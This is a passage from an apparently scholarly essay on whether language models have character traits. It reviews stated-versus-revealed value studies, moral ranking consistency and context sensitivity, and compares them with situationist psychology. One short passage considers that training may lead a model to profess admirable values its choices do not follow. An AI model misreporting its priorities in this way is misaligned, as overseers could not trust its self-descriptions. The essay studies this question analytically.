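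The closest parallel comes from concept injection. Lederman and Mahowald compare their models, which detect an anomaly and then guess "apple", with the people Nisbett and Wilson describe, who notice that something has happened in their minds and make up the rest. Lindsey found a similar effect when he forced the word "bread" into a model's reply. The model normally described the word as an accident. But when he had also injected the concept of bread into the activations beforehand, the model described the word as intended. People can likewise fail to notice when an experimenter swaps the outcome of their choice.

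The comparison is weaker for dispositions. The shoppers were wrong about why they made one choice, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would do something. A person can be wrong about why she is generous and still know that she gives often. Nobody has given people the same test with the same controls, so we don't know whether asking someone about "people in general" would predict her conduct as well as asking her about herself.

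The errors people and models make in describing themselves also have different origins. A vain man's self-description is distorted but still based on himself, so someone who knows how vain he is can correct for it. A model's self-description seems to come largely from text about AI assistants. It resembles the answers of a new employee who has read the job description and is asked how he handles angry customers. Correcting his answers for flattery would make them a better account of the job, but they would still reveal little about him.

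The human case therefore supports the view that having a trait doesn't require self-knowledge, but it gives no reason to think that models have traits. The evidence for people's traits comes from friends, employers and enemies who have watched them act, and attributing traits to models would require the same kind of evidence.

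## Professed values compared with choices

Many studies compare the values a model professes with the choices it makes. Researchers first ask the model which values it holds, or which of two values matters more, and use the answers to rank its stated preferences. They then present cases in which values conflict and infer a second ranking, its revealed preferences, from the options the model picks. If the model chooses according to the values it professes, the two rankings should roughly match.

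Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, built 15,000 such cases from 3,000 posts in which Reddit users asked for advice. In one, a separated parent has a three-year-old son. The boy's father phoned to say goodnight and mentioned that he would take the boy to his new partner's house at the weekend, because she was having a bouncy castle in the garden. The parent doesn't mind the new relationship, and the two mostly get along. But they agreed last year to talk before introducing their son to a new partner, and the father now denies it. He compares the visit to meeting a female friend and her daughter, and he says he doesn't need permission. The parent asks for advice, and the model must pick one of four actions:

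- A: demand, as a parent, a say in all future plans that involve the son and new partners.
- B: propose a meeting with the father to go over the agreement and make it clear.
- C: think about how much the boy will enjoy the day rather than about the introduction.
- D: remind the father of the family traditions and values that both parents agreed to uphold, and of how the visit might affect them.

A language model wrote each action to express one of ten values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A, C and D seem to express power, hedonism and tradition. One answer reveals little, but over thousands of cases the researchers could count how often a model favoured each value.

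Ten models and 47 people answered questions of this kind and filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. The two measures correlated at 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models. That difference is negligible with only ten values to compare, so the models' choices seem to match their professed values about as closely as people's do. The models' choices were also steadier than their self-descriptions, since rewording the prompt changed their questionnaire scores by about 9 per cent and their choices by 2.5 per cent.

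The ten models made almost identical choices. Their profiles correlated with each other at 0.99 or higher, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. But the average human profile also correlated with the models' at 0.99. Some options may just be better advice, and Doris would treat a choice that nearly everyone makes as weak evidence of anyone's character.

### How large the gap is

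Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared models' professed values with their choices, one value at a time. They used 56 values from Schwartz's theory, such as honesty, wealth and social power, and 132 settings, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics. For each value in each setting, they had a model write one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, 14,784 actions in all. Seven models then rated their agreement with each value while imagining that they came from the country in question, and separately chose between the two actions. For work in India, for example, one model rejected social power, meaning control over others, but chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and hold everyone to deadlines.

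Their main measure is the F1 score for disagreement,

$$F_1 = \frac{2b}{2b+m},$$

where $b$ is the number of cases in which a model both rejected the value and chose the action against it, and $m$ is the number of mismatches. The scores ran from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match.

These scores look poor partly because the formula leaves out every case in which a model endorsed a value and acted on it, and 70 to 80 per cent of the answers were endorsements. By a plain count, word and choice conflicted in only 14 to 19 per cent of the 7,392 cases. GPT-4o-mini had 1,144 mismatches, so its score implies that $b$ was about 740 and that it endorsed the value and acted on it in about 5,500 cases. If the formula had counted these cases instead of $b$, GPT-4o-mini would have scored about 0.91 and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 0.89. However, plain counts overstate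 consistency, because two unrelated sets of mostly positive answers also match most of the time. GPT-4o-mini's answers matched in 85 per cent of cases, but about 71 per cent would have matched by chance.

Some of the mismatches may come from flaws in the actions. People from nine of the countries checked a sample and found that about one action in eight did not express the attitude it was meant to. Other actions are too extreme to be a fair test. One model endorsed loyalty but, as plenty of loyal people would, chose to criticise members of its religious group publicly when it disagreed with them rather than give them unwavering support in every instance.

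### General principles and particular cases

A general principle also leaves room for exceptions. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models 23 general questions, each in 11 wordings, and 124 concrete ones. They measured the deviation

$$D = |P(A \mid \text{context}) - P(A)|,$$

where $P(A)$ is how often the model endorsed its preferred principle in general and $P(A \mid \text{context})$ is how often it followed that principle in the concrete cases. The average was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84 per cent of the general questions, even though the prompts demanded a choice, so the team left it out.

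In one example, GPT-4.1 agreed that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then had a driverless car swerve into one person to spare five, but not into two. Gu and colleagues count the second answer as a deviation from utilitarianism, the view that the best act is the one with the best total outcome. But the model had been asked only about sacrificing one person, so it might consistently follow a rule that permits sacrificing one to save five but forbids sacrificing two.

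The measure $D$ can't distinguish such a rule from a coin toss. Suppose a model endorses the sacrifice in 10 of 11 wordings, and the concrete cases are split evenly between one victim and two. If the model strictly follows the rule, it swerves in half the cases, so $D = |0.5 - 0.91| = 0.41$. It would get the same score on average if it tossed a coin each time.

Several of the general questions do not ask about the model's own values. One asks whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, and GPT-4.1 answered yes. It picked the better-looking partner when playing a man called Peter and the richer one when playing a woman called Kate. These choices may reflect a gender stereotype, but they don't contradict anything the model had professed about itself.

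### Reasoning before giving advice

People often act against their values in haste, so a model might follow its values better if it reasoned first. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) tested this idea in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, using 4,941 requests for advice. For each request, the model stated whether good advice should encourage, discourage or be neutral towards each of Schwartz's ten values. It then wrote its advice twice, once immediately and once after reasoning in four steps. Another model judged which values the advice promoted. The model stated its values for the same situation in which it gave advice, so a change of context can't explain any mismatch.

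The team averaged the F1 scores for the three possible attitudes. Random answers would score about 0.30. GPT-4o scored 0.451 when it answered immediately and 0.422 when it reasoned first. On a sample of 500 requests, reasoning also lowered the scores of two small open models by about 0.04, but it raised Gemini 3 Flash's by 0.02. Reasoning therefore didn't close the gap in any of the four models, and it slightly widened the gap in three.

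Much of this gap consists of endorsed values that the judge didn't find in the advice. In 85 per cent of cases, GPT-4o's stated aims for its advice included encouraging self-direction; the figures were 82 per cent for benevolence and 81 per cent for security. The judge counted a value only if the recommendation would change without it. A few sentences of advice seldom depend on three values at once, and the scoring treated any value the judge didn't find as neutral. The advice could therefore get a low score even if it was compatible with everything the model had endorsed.

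Rakshit and colleagues call the failure "pseudo-deliberation" because the advice often dropped values mentioned in the reasoning. GPT-4o mentioned power in its reasoning in 1,050 cases, but its advice was neutral on power in 872 of them. But people who deliberate well also set aside some of what they consider. When the team listed the missing or distorted values and had GPT-4o rewrite its immediate advice up to twice, the score rose to 0.58, so the model could express the values when told to. The same judge guided the rewriting and scored the result, but human raters also preferred the rewritten advice in about two thirds of the comparisons in which they had a preference.

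### When a model may answer "it depends"

Most of these experiments force a choice. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested the effect of changing only the available answers. They used 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas from Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* In a typical dilemma, an AI system must choose between exposing a lie, which serves truthfulness, and letting it stand to save a life, which serves protection and care.

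Mahajan and colleagues got the stated ranking by asking 24 models, for every pair of values, which one should generally take priority. They got the revealed ranking by treating each dilemma as a match won by the values behind the chosen action, and rating the values the way chess federations rate players. They computed Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$, the ordinary correlation applied to ranks, between the two rankings.

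When models had to choose every time, the correlation between Llama 3.1 405B's stated values and its choices in dilemmas was about 0.2, which is not distinguishable from zero with 16 values. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal" or "it depends" while stating its values and the researchers dropped those answers. It rose for other models too. But when models could also give these answers in the dilemmas, many of the correlations fell to around zero or below.

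A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. A model firmly ranks both privacy and truthfulness above creativity but has almost no preference between the two. It faces ten dilemmas for each pair of these three values.

| Pair | Stated, must choose | Stated, may abstain | Dilemmas, must choose | Dilemmas, may abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy or creativity | privacy | privacy | privacy 9, creativity 1 | creativity 1, abstains 9 |
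| Truthfulness or creativity | truthfulness | truthfulness | truthfulness 9, creativity 1 | truthfulness 1, abstains 9 |
| Privacy or truthfulness | truthfulness | "it depends" | privacy 6, truthfulness 4 | abstains 10 |

If the model must always choose, it states the order truthfulness, privacy, creativity. In the dilemmas, privacy wins 15 of its 20 matches, truthfulness 13 and creativity 2. The two rankings differ only in the order of privacy and truthfulness, which are nearly tied, and the rank correlation $\rho$ between them is 0.5.

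If the model may abstain when stating its values, it abstains on the near tie between privacy and truthfulness. The two then share first place, creativity is last, and the rank correlation $\rho$ between stated and revealed values rises to 0.87. If the model may also abstain in the dilemmas, only two decisions remain. One is the unusual case in which creativity beat privacy, perhaps because the private facts were already public. The revealed order becomes truthfulness, creativity, privacy, and $\rho$ falls to 0, although the model's priorities have not changed.

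Llama's improvement works like the second step, because its choices in the dilemmas stayed the same and all of the improvement came from removing statements it made only because it had to answer. Where it had a definite preference in the abstract, its choices tended to match it. The higher figure covers fewer comparisons, though, because models abstained between 48 and 100 per cent of the time when stating their values.

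The drop in the last version is weak evidence about whether models act on their values, because it depends on the few dilemmas in which they did not abstain. Forcing a choice is also more defensible in a concrete case than in an abstract one. The office manager's model must either delete a file or leave it, although it can ask her first.

Mahajan and colleagues also put a model's own stated ranking into its system prompt and told it to follow the ranking strictly. This often made the model's choices match the ranking less well, and consistently did so for Claude models. So the gap isn't just due to models not being reminded of their values.

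### Four explanations of a gap

Training may have taught the model to profess admirable values without shaping its choices as much. If so, its choices should follow a stable ranking of values, and its statements should differ from that ranking in ways that make the model look better. When Huang and colleagues reworded the prompts, choices varied less than questionnaire scores, which fits this explanation. To call the model insincere, a researcher would also have to show that it has information about its real priorities and misreports them, which none of these experiments tested.

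The values may instead be too weak to rank. If so, the near ties should cause most of the disagreement, and removing them should improve the match between professed values and choices, as it did for Llama 3.1 405B.

If a model's values depend on context, no single ranking of them will describe its choices, but a set of rules for which value takes priority in which context will. In dilemmas about a driverless car, for example, the number of victims might always determine the model's choice. Such a model has conditional traits, and averaging its choices across contexts makes it look erratic.

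The last possibility is that the model has no values. Its choices would then be inconsistent even within one kind of situation, and neither dropping the near ties nor adding conditions would reveal a ranking of values. A correlation of zero between professed values and choices is compatible with all four explanations.

Ignorance is a less likely cause. When Huang and colleagues told four models to pick the option that best expressed a given value, the models chose correctly 89 per cent of the time.

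### Choices that are also only words

Economists infer revealed preferences from purchases, for which people pay, but most of the "actions" in these experiments are answers to hypothetical cases. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) objects that the models tested by Gu and colleagues faced no consequences, and reports experiments in which models must carry out the tasks they choose. Saying what one would do in a hypothetical case is still a form of self-description, so many of the reported gaps are between general and specific answers. Contreras likewise found that models' ratings of statements were unrelated to the responses they picked in described situations.

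The advice studied by Rakshit and colleagues is closer to real conduct, because giving advice is part of a chatbot's job. Hypothetical answers can also help predict conduct. Chiu and colleagues found that the values they inferred from the dilemmas helped to predict risky behaviour on HarmBench, a separate test of responses to harmful requests.

### The argument from hypocrisy

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Nunes and colleagues accused models of "moral hypocrisy" in 2024 because the models' concrete judgments departed from their abstract principles. To accuse models of hypocrisy is to assume that they have a character, since a hypocrite's conduct follows a settled pattern, though an eliminativist might take the same mismatch as evidence that they have none.

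If a model's choices reveal a different ranking from the one it professes, it has a lasting disposition to choose that way, which is a trait. One of the risk questions used by Gu and colleagues may be an example. GPT-4.1 stated the same principle in every wording but followed it in none of the concrete cases. Someone who ignored that principle and looked at the model's earlier choices could still have predicted its later ones.

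A defender of eliminativism can reply that hypocrisy also involves a motive, such as wanting admiration, and that nobody has shown this motive in a model. That is a good reason to avoid the word "hypocrite", but it doesn't show that the model lacks a disposition to profess some values and choose by others. Post-training could have produced a separate habit for each.

However, the pattern in the choices counts only if it concerns values. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo had 1,421 mismatches, and in 1,385 of them it rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it. Together with its score, those figures imply that it chose the action expressing the value about 97 per cent of the time, whatever the value was. That could be just a tendency to pick the affirmative sentence.

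The gap between professed values and choices threatens folk character theory only if the choices follow no pattern of their own. Checking whether the choices are consistent with one another is a better test of this than checking whether the same dilemmas produce the same ranking twice. Mahajan and colleagues set the temperature to zero and point out that identical runs then give very stable rankings, but at that setting even an arbitrary choice would repeat.

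Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether five models' moral choices fit a consistent ranking. They paired seven moral principles, including physical care, fairness and loyalty, and asked which of two violations was worse for each of the 21 pairs. If a model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, but C worse than A, no ranking can represent its choices. The team repeated the test with six sets of violations, each in two presentation orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. They read the probability that the model gave to each option instead of sampling answers.

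The more probable choices formed a consistent ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, but in only 8 of those did the model give every choice a probability of at least 0.9. Wasson and colleagues stress how weak this structure is, but tossing coins would produce a consistent ranking only about 0.24 per cent of the time, because only $7! = 5{,}040$ of the $2^{21}$ possible outcomes of 21 tosses give one.

Some of that order may reflect the position of the options rather than morality. If the principles always appeared in the same sequence, a model that always picked the first option would also produce a perfect ranking, and swapping the options would reverse it. Something close to this happened in one of Grok's sets. Swapping the options changed the ranking, or where it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

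When the researchers averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of these models, the average ranking matched none of the sets it came from, so averaging hid the differences between sets. Rankings computed from thousands of pooled dilemmas, like those in the studies of stated and revealed preferences, could also be artefacts of pooling.

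The models also differed a good deal. GPT-5.2 had a consistent ranking in 10 of its 12 sets and a decisive one in 6, and its results stayed the same in half of the comparisons when the order was swapped. Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast never gave the same ranking in both orders. There is little basis for calling those three hypocritical on these questions, because their choices do not reveal a settled ranking that their stated values could contradict. The method requires reasoning to be switched off, so all five models might make more or less orderly choices when they reason first.

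## Changing the situation, in models and in people

Swapping two answer options can reverse a model's moral ranking, which might suggest that the model has no character. Psychologists have argued over similar findings about people since the 1920s, because people also behave differently when trivial features of their surroundings change. Situationists concluded that broad traits explain much less than people generally suppose. By the 1980s many psychologists had turned away from situationism, and the replies they developed may also help defend the idea that models have traits. A few of those replies work better for models than for people, while others rely on a person's having one body and one life.

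### Children, callers and bystanders

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave schoolchildren many chances to cheat, lie and steal. As *Character and Consistency* recounts, the children's honesty varied even between quite similar situations, and Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was "a function of the situation" rather than something inside the child.

Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, compares the consistency that researchers have measured with the consistency that people expect. In one study, people were asked to suppose that one person had been more honest than another on one occasion. They put the chance of the same order on the next occasion at about 80 per cent. If honesty scores follow a normal distribution and correlate at $r$ between the two occasions, this chance is

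$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

An 80 per cent chance requires a correlation of about 0.81. The measured correlation was 0.23, which gives a 57 per cent chance, only slightly better than a coin toss.

Walter Mischel intensified the dispute in *Personality and Assessment* (1968), where he reported that measures of personality seldom correlated above about 0.30 with what people did in a particular situation. A correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9 per cent of the variance in behaviour ($0.30^2 = 0.09$).

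The philosophers Gilbert Harman (1999) and Doris later used this research to argue against virtue ethics. They relied mostly on experiments about helping and harming, in which a small change in the situation had a large effect on what people did.

| Experiment | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phone booth (1972) | whether a caller had just found a dime in the coin slot | 14 of 16 callers with a dime helped a woman who dropped her papers, against 1 of 25 without |
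| Lady in distress (1969) | whether an unresponsive stranger was in the room | 70 per cent of people on their own reacted to a crash and screams next door, against 7 per cent with the stranger |
| Good Samaritan (1973) | whether a passer-by was in a hurry | 63 per cent of unhurried people helped someone in apparent distress, against 10 per cent of hurried people |
| Obedience (1974) | whether two experimenters contradicted each other | 65 per cent gave shocks they believed lethal under one experimenter; when two disagreed at 150 volts, participants stopped within one further step |

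The phone-booth experiment tested each caller only once, so it did not directly show anyone behaving inconsistently. But if its percentages held for callers in general, at least five in six would have helped if they found a dime and not otherwise, even though no compassionate person would consider finding a dime a reason to help.

Some of these findings have held up better than others in later research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports replication problems with the phone-booth study, although many other experiments found that a good mood makes people more helpful. It also reports calls to remove the Stanford prison experiment, which situationists also often cite, from psychology textbooks. According to FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, later studies do support the general idea that people are less likely to help when others are present, though the effect depends on the kind of emergency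 and on who the others are.

In a study of 219 CCTV recordings of public aggression, most bystanders did nothing. An average of 16.3 were present and only 3.8 intervened. The study seems to contradict this because somebody stepped in 91 per cent of the time, but that figure is the share of incidents in which at least one person intervened.

Doris concludes from this research that differences in behaviour owe more to situations than to differences between people, that broad traits predict behaviour poorly, and that good and bad dispositions often coexist in one person. One Auschwitz doctor, for example, had earlier treated Jewish patients in secret when the law forbade it.

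None of this rules out lasting dispositions in people. Doris accepts "local" traits, which show reliably in one narrow kind of situation. A person might always help after finding a dime in a coin slot and never after finding the slot empty. Of the five commitments, he rejects breadth and keeps persistence. Harman once wrote that there might be no such thing as character, but by 2009 he had decided that social psychology does not show this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, hardly anybody in either field holds the eliminativist view that traits do not exist, since it would mean that individuals do not differ in their dispositions at all.

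### Pooling many acts

Seymour Epstein replied that a single act is a poor measure of a trait. One chance to cheat is as small a sample of a person's honesty as one exam question is of a student's knowledge of history. If $k$ acts correlate with one another at $r$ on average, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of their total as $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$, the same expression as Cronbach's alpha for a questionnaire.

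Suppose the office manager scores several models for caution on 25 jobs, and the scores on any two jobs correlate at 0.2 across models. The average over the 25 jobs then has a reliability of $5/5.8 \approx 0.86$, which means the models' averages would correlate at 0.86 with their averages on 25 more jobs of the same variety.

She would still be bad at predicting the next job. An average of $k$ acts correlates with one further act at only

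$$r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}},$$

which is 0.42 here and could never exceed $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$, however many jobs she pooled. Her 25 observations account for about 17 per cent of the variance in the next one. Doris makes this point against Epstein, who himself called the prediction of particular acts in particular situations "usually hopeless". Doris adds that pooling tells us little about a virtue if all the situations are easy ones.

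Both are right about different uses of a trait. If the manager is choosing a model to do a thousand jobs and wants as few bad deletions as possible, she needs an average. The average is much less useful if she is about to give a model access to the only copy of the company's accounts.

### How strong situations are

David Funder and Daniel Ozer (1983) asked whether situations predict behavior any better than traits do. They converted the results of several famous experiments, including those on obedience and hurry, into correlations and got values around 0.4. These are higher than Mischel's 0.30 for traits, but not by enough to make traits look worthless in comparison. Taken at face value, the phone-booth result corresponds to a correlation of 0.85, which is so much higher than the others that it would be suspicious even without the replication problems.

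In *Character and Consistency*, Doris answers that no situationist he knows of thought that situations almost completely determine behaviour. But the comparison corrects the common mistake of inferring that if a trait explains 9 per cent of the variance, the situation explains the other 91 per cent. Part of that remainder is chance, and part comes from different people reacting differently to the same situation.

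Some of the variation in behavior is also sensible. The hurried people in the Good Samaritan experiment had promised to give a talk, and keeping a promise matters too. But finding a dime doesn't give anyone a reason to be more helpful, and some of the hurried people apparently never noticed the person in distress, so they weren't weighing their promise against helping.

### Stable patterns of change

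Mischel complained that readers had misunderstood his book to mean that people show no consistencies. He and Yuichi Shoda later described personality as a set of if-then rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they and their colleagues watched children at a summer camp and recorded how aggressively each child reacted in situations such as teasing by another child or a warning from an adult. One child might lash out when teased but take a warning calmly, while another might do the reverse. Mischel and Shoda treated such changes in behaviour between situations as part of a child's personality.

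An if-then rule is a conditional trait, and an average can hide it. Suppose two models ask for confirmation at the following rates.

| | Before deleting a file | Before emailing clients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 per cent | 30 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Model B | 30 per cent | 90 per cent | 60 per cent |

They are equally cautious on average, but the manager should let only Model A near her files.

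Mischel and Shoda also distinguish the situation as an observer would describe it from what it means to the person in it. A man may react defensively to criticism both at the office and at the bowling alley. An observer would call these two situations, but they count as one for predicting how he will react.

William Fleeson (2001) treated traits as distributions. He had people report how they were behaving several times a day and found that most of them acted in both quite outgoing and quite withdrawn ways within the same week, but each person's average stayed much the same from week to week. On this account, an extravert has outgoing moments more often but still has plenty of quiet ones. Some kinds of behaviour vary less than others. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate* notes that how loudly someone talks is likely to be consistent across situations, whereas trying to impress people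 depends more on the occasion.

### Splitting the variance

A simple equation shows how these replies fit together. Let $y_{ms}$ be how cautiously model $m$ behaves on one occasion in situation $s$:

$$y_{ms} = \mu + S_s + M_m + I_{ms} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $S_s$ is the effect of the situation on every model, and $M_m$ is how much more cautious this model generally is than others. The interaction $I_{ms}$ is how far this model departs from that general level in this situation, and $\varepsilon$ is noise, which differs from run to run.

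Suppose that situations account for 50 per cent of the variance, models for 10, the interaction between them for 25 and noise for 15. These numbers are invented. A broad trait, such as how cautious a model is on average, then explains 10 per cent. A full list of conditional traits also covers the interaction, so it explains up to 35 per cent.

Within any one situation, $S_s$ is the same for all the models, so the remaining variance is 50. If the manager tests the models twice in the same situation, their scores correlate at $(10+25)/50 = 0.70$. If she tests them in two different situations and the interactions are unrelated, the correlation is $10/50 = 0.20$. The models therefore show strong persistence and weak breadth, which is roughly what Doris believes about people. If she averaged their scores over 25 different situations, as in Epstein's reply, the reliability would still be 0.86.

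Thirty-five per cent is an upper limit because the manager has to learn each interaction by watching. In a situation she has never tested, she knows nothing about $I_{ms}$, so the figure falls to 10 per cent, plus whatever she gains from knowing how models in general behave there.

Researchers can separate the interaction between individual and situation from noise only if they observe the same individual in the same situation more than once. This is difficult with people, since a caller who has already found a dime planted in a pay phone will be suspicious of the next one, but easy with a model, which has no memory of the first trial.

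### Smelly strangers and pleasant breakfasts

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) adapted the human experiments for models. It used 30 short texts and 30 images that should make no difference to a moral question, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. In one pleasant text, "you" make breakfast on a Saturday and settle down with the newspaper. In a neutral one, you untangle an elaborate hairdo after a party. In an unpleasant one, a filthy drunk grabs your sleeve outside a train station. The set excluded anything extreme, such as a death in the family, because that could excuse someone from an ordinary duty.

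They put each text before 687 clear moral cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, and 680 ambiguous ones. The model had to choose between two actions, and the team read off the probability it gave to each. Where one action followed a moral rule and the other broke it, they computed

$$\frac{p(\text{follows})}{p(\text{follows}) + p(\text{breaks})}.$$

The averages for the clear cases, in per cent, were as follows.

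| Model | No text | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 86.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 66.5 |

Unpleasant texts reduced rule-following in Llama by over 30 per cent on average, but neutral texts, such as a story about hair, produced more than two thirds of that fall. The team presented the options in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50 per cent. In the ambiguous cases Llama's score fell from 56.1 to 51.2 per cent, close to that level. The long, irrelevant texts probably made this small model lose track of the question rather than making it callous.

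Qwen is a better parallel to the human experiments. Neutral texts didn't lower its score, while unpleasant ones lowered it by nearly 12 points, so the content of the story mattered. The scores of GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model of the four, barely changed, and in the ambiguous cases none of the changes from the no-text condition was statistically significant. Images generally had weaker effects than texts in the two models tested with them, and no average differed from the no-image average by more than about 2.2 points.

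Differences between models account for about 65 per cent of the variance among the table's 16 averages, the kind of text for 14 per cent and the interaction for 20 per cent. On those figures, knowing which model is answering helps far more in predicting an average than knowing what the model has just read. Without Llama, however, the shares become 21, 39 and 40 per cent. Any such split depends on which models and situations the researcher includes, as it does in studies of people. These shares also leave out differences between moral cases, because each average covers hundreds of cases.

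The ranking of the models is more stable. GPT-4.1 comes first and Llama last in all four columns, and the only change is that Qwen and Gemma swap places after unpleasant texts. Fleeson's reply applies here, since the models' scores vary with the texts they are given, but around different levels.

Shaw and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling a model to ignore morally irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made Gemma and Llama more sensitive to that context. Written reasoning reduced the effect in the clear cases but did not remove it. Their practical suggestion follows the situationist advice to people to avoid temptation rather than rely on willpower. Developers could reduce a case to its facts before asking the model for a decision. The office manager could start the file job in a new conversation instead of one that already contains an angry exchange with a client.

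### Places and life events

*PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models a personality inventory and told them that they were in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or had been through one of six life events, such as marriage or the loss of a job. It tested four models and two agent frameworks, which are programs that wrap a model in extra instructions, memory and tools. Without a place or event, the trait scores varied very little over five runs, even with the answer options shuffled.

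When the models were given a setting, their scores changed, often as one would expect of a person. Gemini 2.0 Flash described itself as more extraverted after a marriage or the start of a relationship. After a divorce, GPT-4o-mini reported less extraversion and more neuroticism, and Claude Sonnet 4 reported less conscientiousness and more neuroticism. The sizes of the changes differ greatly between the paper's text and its tables, so only the directions are safe to use.

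It is unclear what these shifts measure. A language model has never been married, so when it is told that it has just divorced, it has to answer as somebody who has. Its answers may simply reflect descriptions of divorced people in its training text.

Another experiment suggests that some of the shifts happen because added text dilutes the persona instruction. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini personas with high or low levels of each trait and then told it about a divorce. Neuroticism rose by up to 6.2 points in the personas that started low but fell by 2.7 in those that started high, although divorce does not usually make anxious people calmer. Extraversion fell in the extraverted personas and rose slightly in the introverted ones. Dilution would produce this pattern, because it should move every score from the extremes towards the middle. Scores near the top or bottom of the scale also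 have little room to move further out.

### Who is in the situation

Pooling acts makes sense only if they belong to one individual. Averaging Anna's behaviour with Ben's would not measure Anna's honesty. With a model, it is less obvious which acts to pool. Experiments that vary the situation make this harder, because the text that describes the situation can also change who is supposed to be in it.

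The stories in the moral experiment had this defect, because they told the model what "you" had smelled at the station and then asked what "you" would do. Shaw and colleagues read some of Qwen's written reasoning and found it predicting what someone who had been through the story would likely do. In one case, Qwen wrote that living with a dirty roommate might have put the user in a bad mood. If the question is how an irritated person would act, the story is relevant, and part of the shift would come from a change of persona. That part would not be evidence that the default assistant's morals depend on smells.

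Shaw and colleagues link this to training. Stories about bad experiences may often excuse the bad behaviour that follows, so a network trained to continue text plausibly will follow that pattern unless post-training overrides it. Defenders of virtue ethics give a similar answer about people, that virtue is possible but rare.

The agent frameworks raise the same difficulty. AutoGen and CAMEL both ran on GPT-4o-mini, but AutoGen scored higher than plain GPT-4o-mini on conscientiousness in the neutral condition. In several of the places, AutoGen's score then fell by nearly 20 points, while GPT-4o-mini's fell by about 2. These are self-reported scores, and the sizes of the changes deserve the same suspicion as before. But if the difference is real, the profile isn't a property of the weights alone, so the manager would need to test the complete product she intends to use.

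Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, ask how well models imitate people. They argue that a person has several identities, such as parent and employee, and that the situation determines which is active. Simulations usually give each imaginary person one fixed description. Harry and Feng compared such simulations with 1,667 Reddit users who had each posted in three communities. When they gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a fixed description, differences between the simulated people accounted for 91 per cent of the variance in its Big Five scores, or 80 per cent if the prompt also mentioned the context. Among the real users, the figure was about 1 per cent. When the simulation selected an identity for each context, the figure fell to 29 per cent.

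The prompted personas were therefore much more consistent than the people they imitated, and behaved almost as folk character theory predicts people will. This is partly because the prompt restated the trait every time, as it did for the personas that reported ADHD. Still, the result counts against the view that the situation alone determines how models behave.

The 1 per cent estimate for real people is unreliable. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), who compiled the data, originally put the share of variation between people at 26 to 28 per cent in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*. The 1 per cent figure corrects for chance differences between people's averages, which would arise even if nobody had a character, because each average rests on only three posts. The trait scores are also unreliable. A language model produced them from two separate analyses of each post, and the correlation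 between the two sets of scores on a single trait was only 0.06 on average. Since each user wrote one post per community, nobody can tell how much of the variation within a person is a stable reaction to the community and how much is noise.

Harry and Feng also prove that, under certain assumptions, a fixed description cannot reproduce a particular person's way of reacting to situations, however large the model. This limits how well a model can stand in for somebody else, but it does not rule out a persona, or the default assistant, having stable reactions of its own, because the proof allows the output to depend on the combination of persona and context in any way.

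### Whether a reordered list is a situation

Many of the inconsistencies in models come from changes that people would not ordinarily call a change of situation, such as reordering the statements in a questionnaire. A defender of traits might say that these changes do not count, because the order of a list neither calls for caution nor makes it harder to be cautious.

That defence proves too much, since a dime in a coin slot doesn't call for compassion either. Situationists found the dime interesting precisely because it was irrelevant. A model also has no surroundings apart from its input, so the earlier questions may be nearly everything that affects its answer. The order of the questions is a tiny part of what affects a person filling in a form, who is also influenced by the room, her mood and what has happened that week.

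It seems better to classify an effect by whether knowing about it helps anyone predict other cases. Finding a dime supposedly puts people in a good mood, which makes them helpful, and someone who knew this could predict what would happen with a free biscuit. The effect of a questionnaire's order usually allows no such prediction. The 44 statements of the Big Five Inventory can be arranged in about $2.7 \times 10^{54}$ orders. At temperature zero, a model may well give the same answers every time it gets the same order, but those answers can't be used to predict what it will do with the next one. In the equation for caution, such effects belong with the noise even though no chance is involved.

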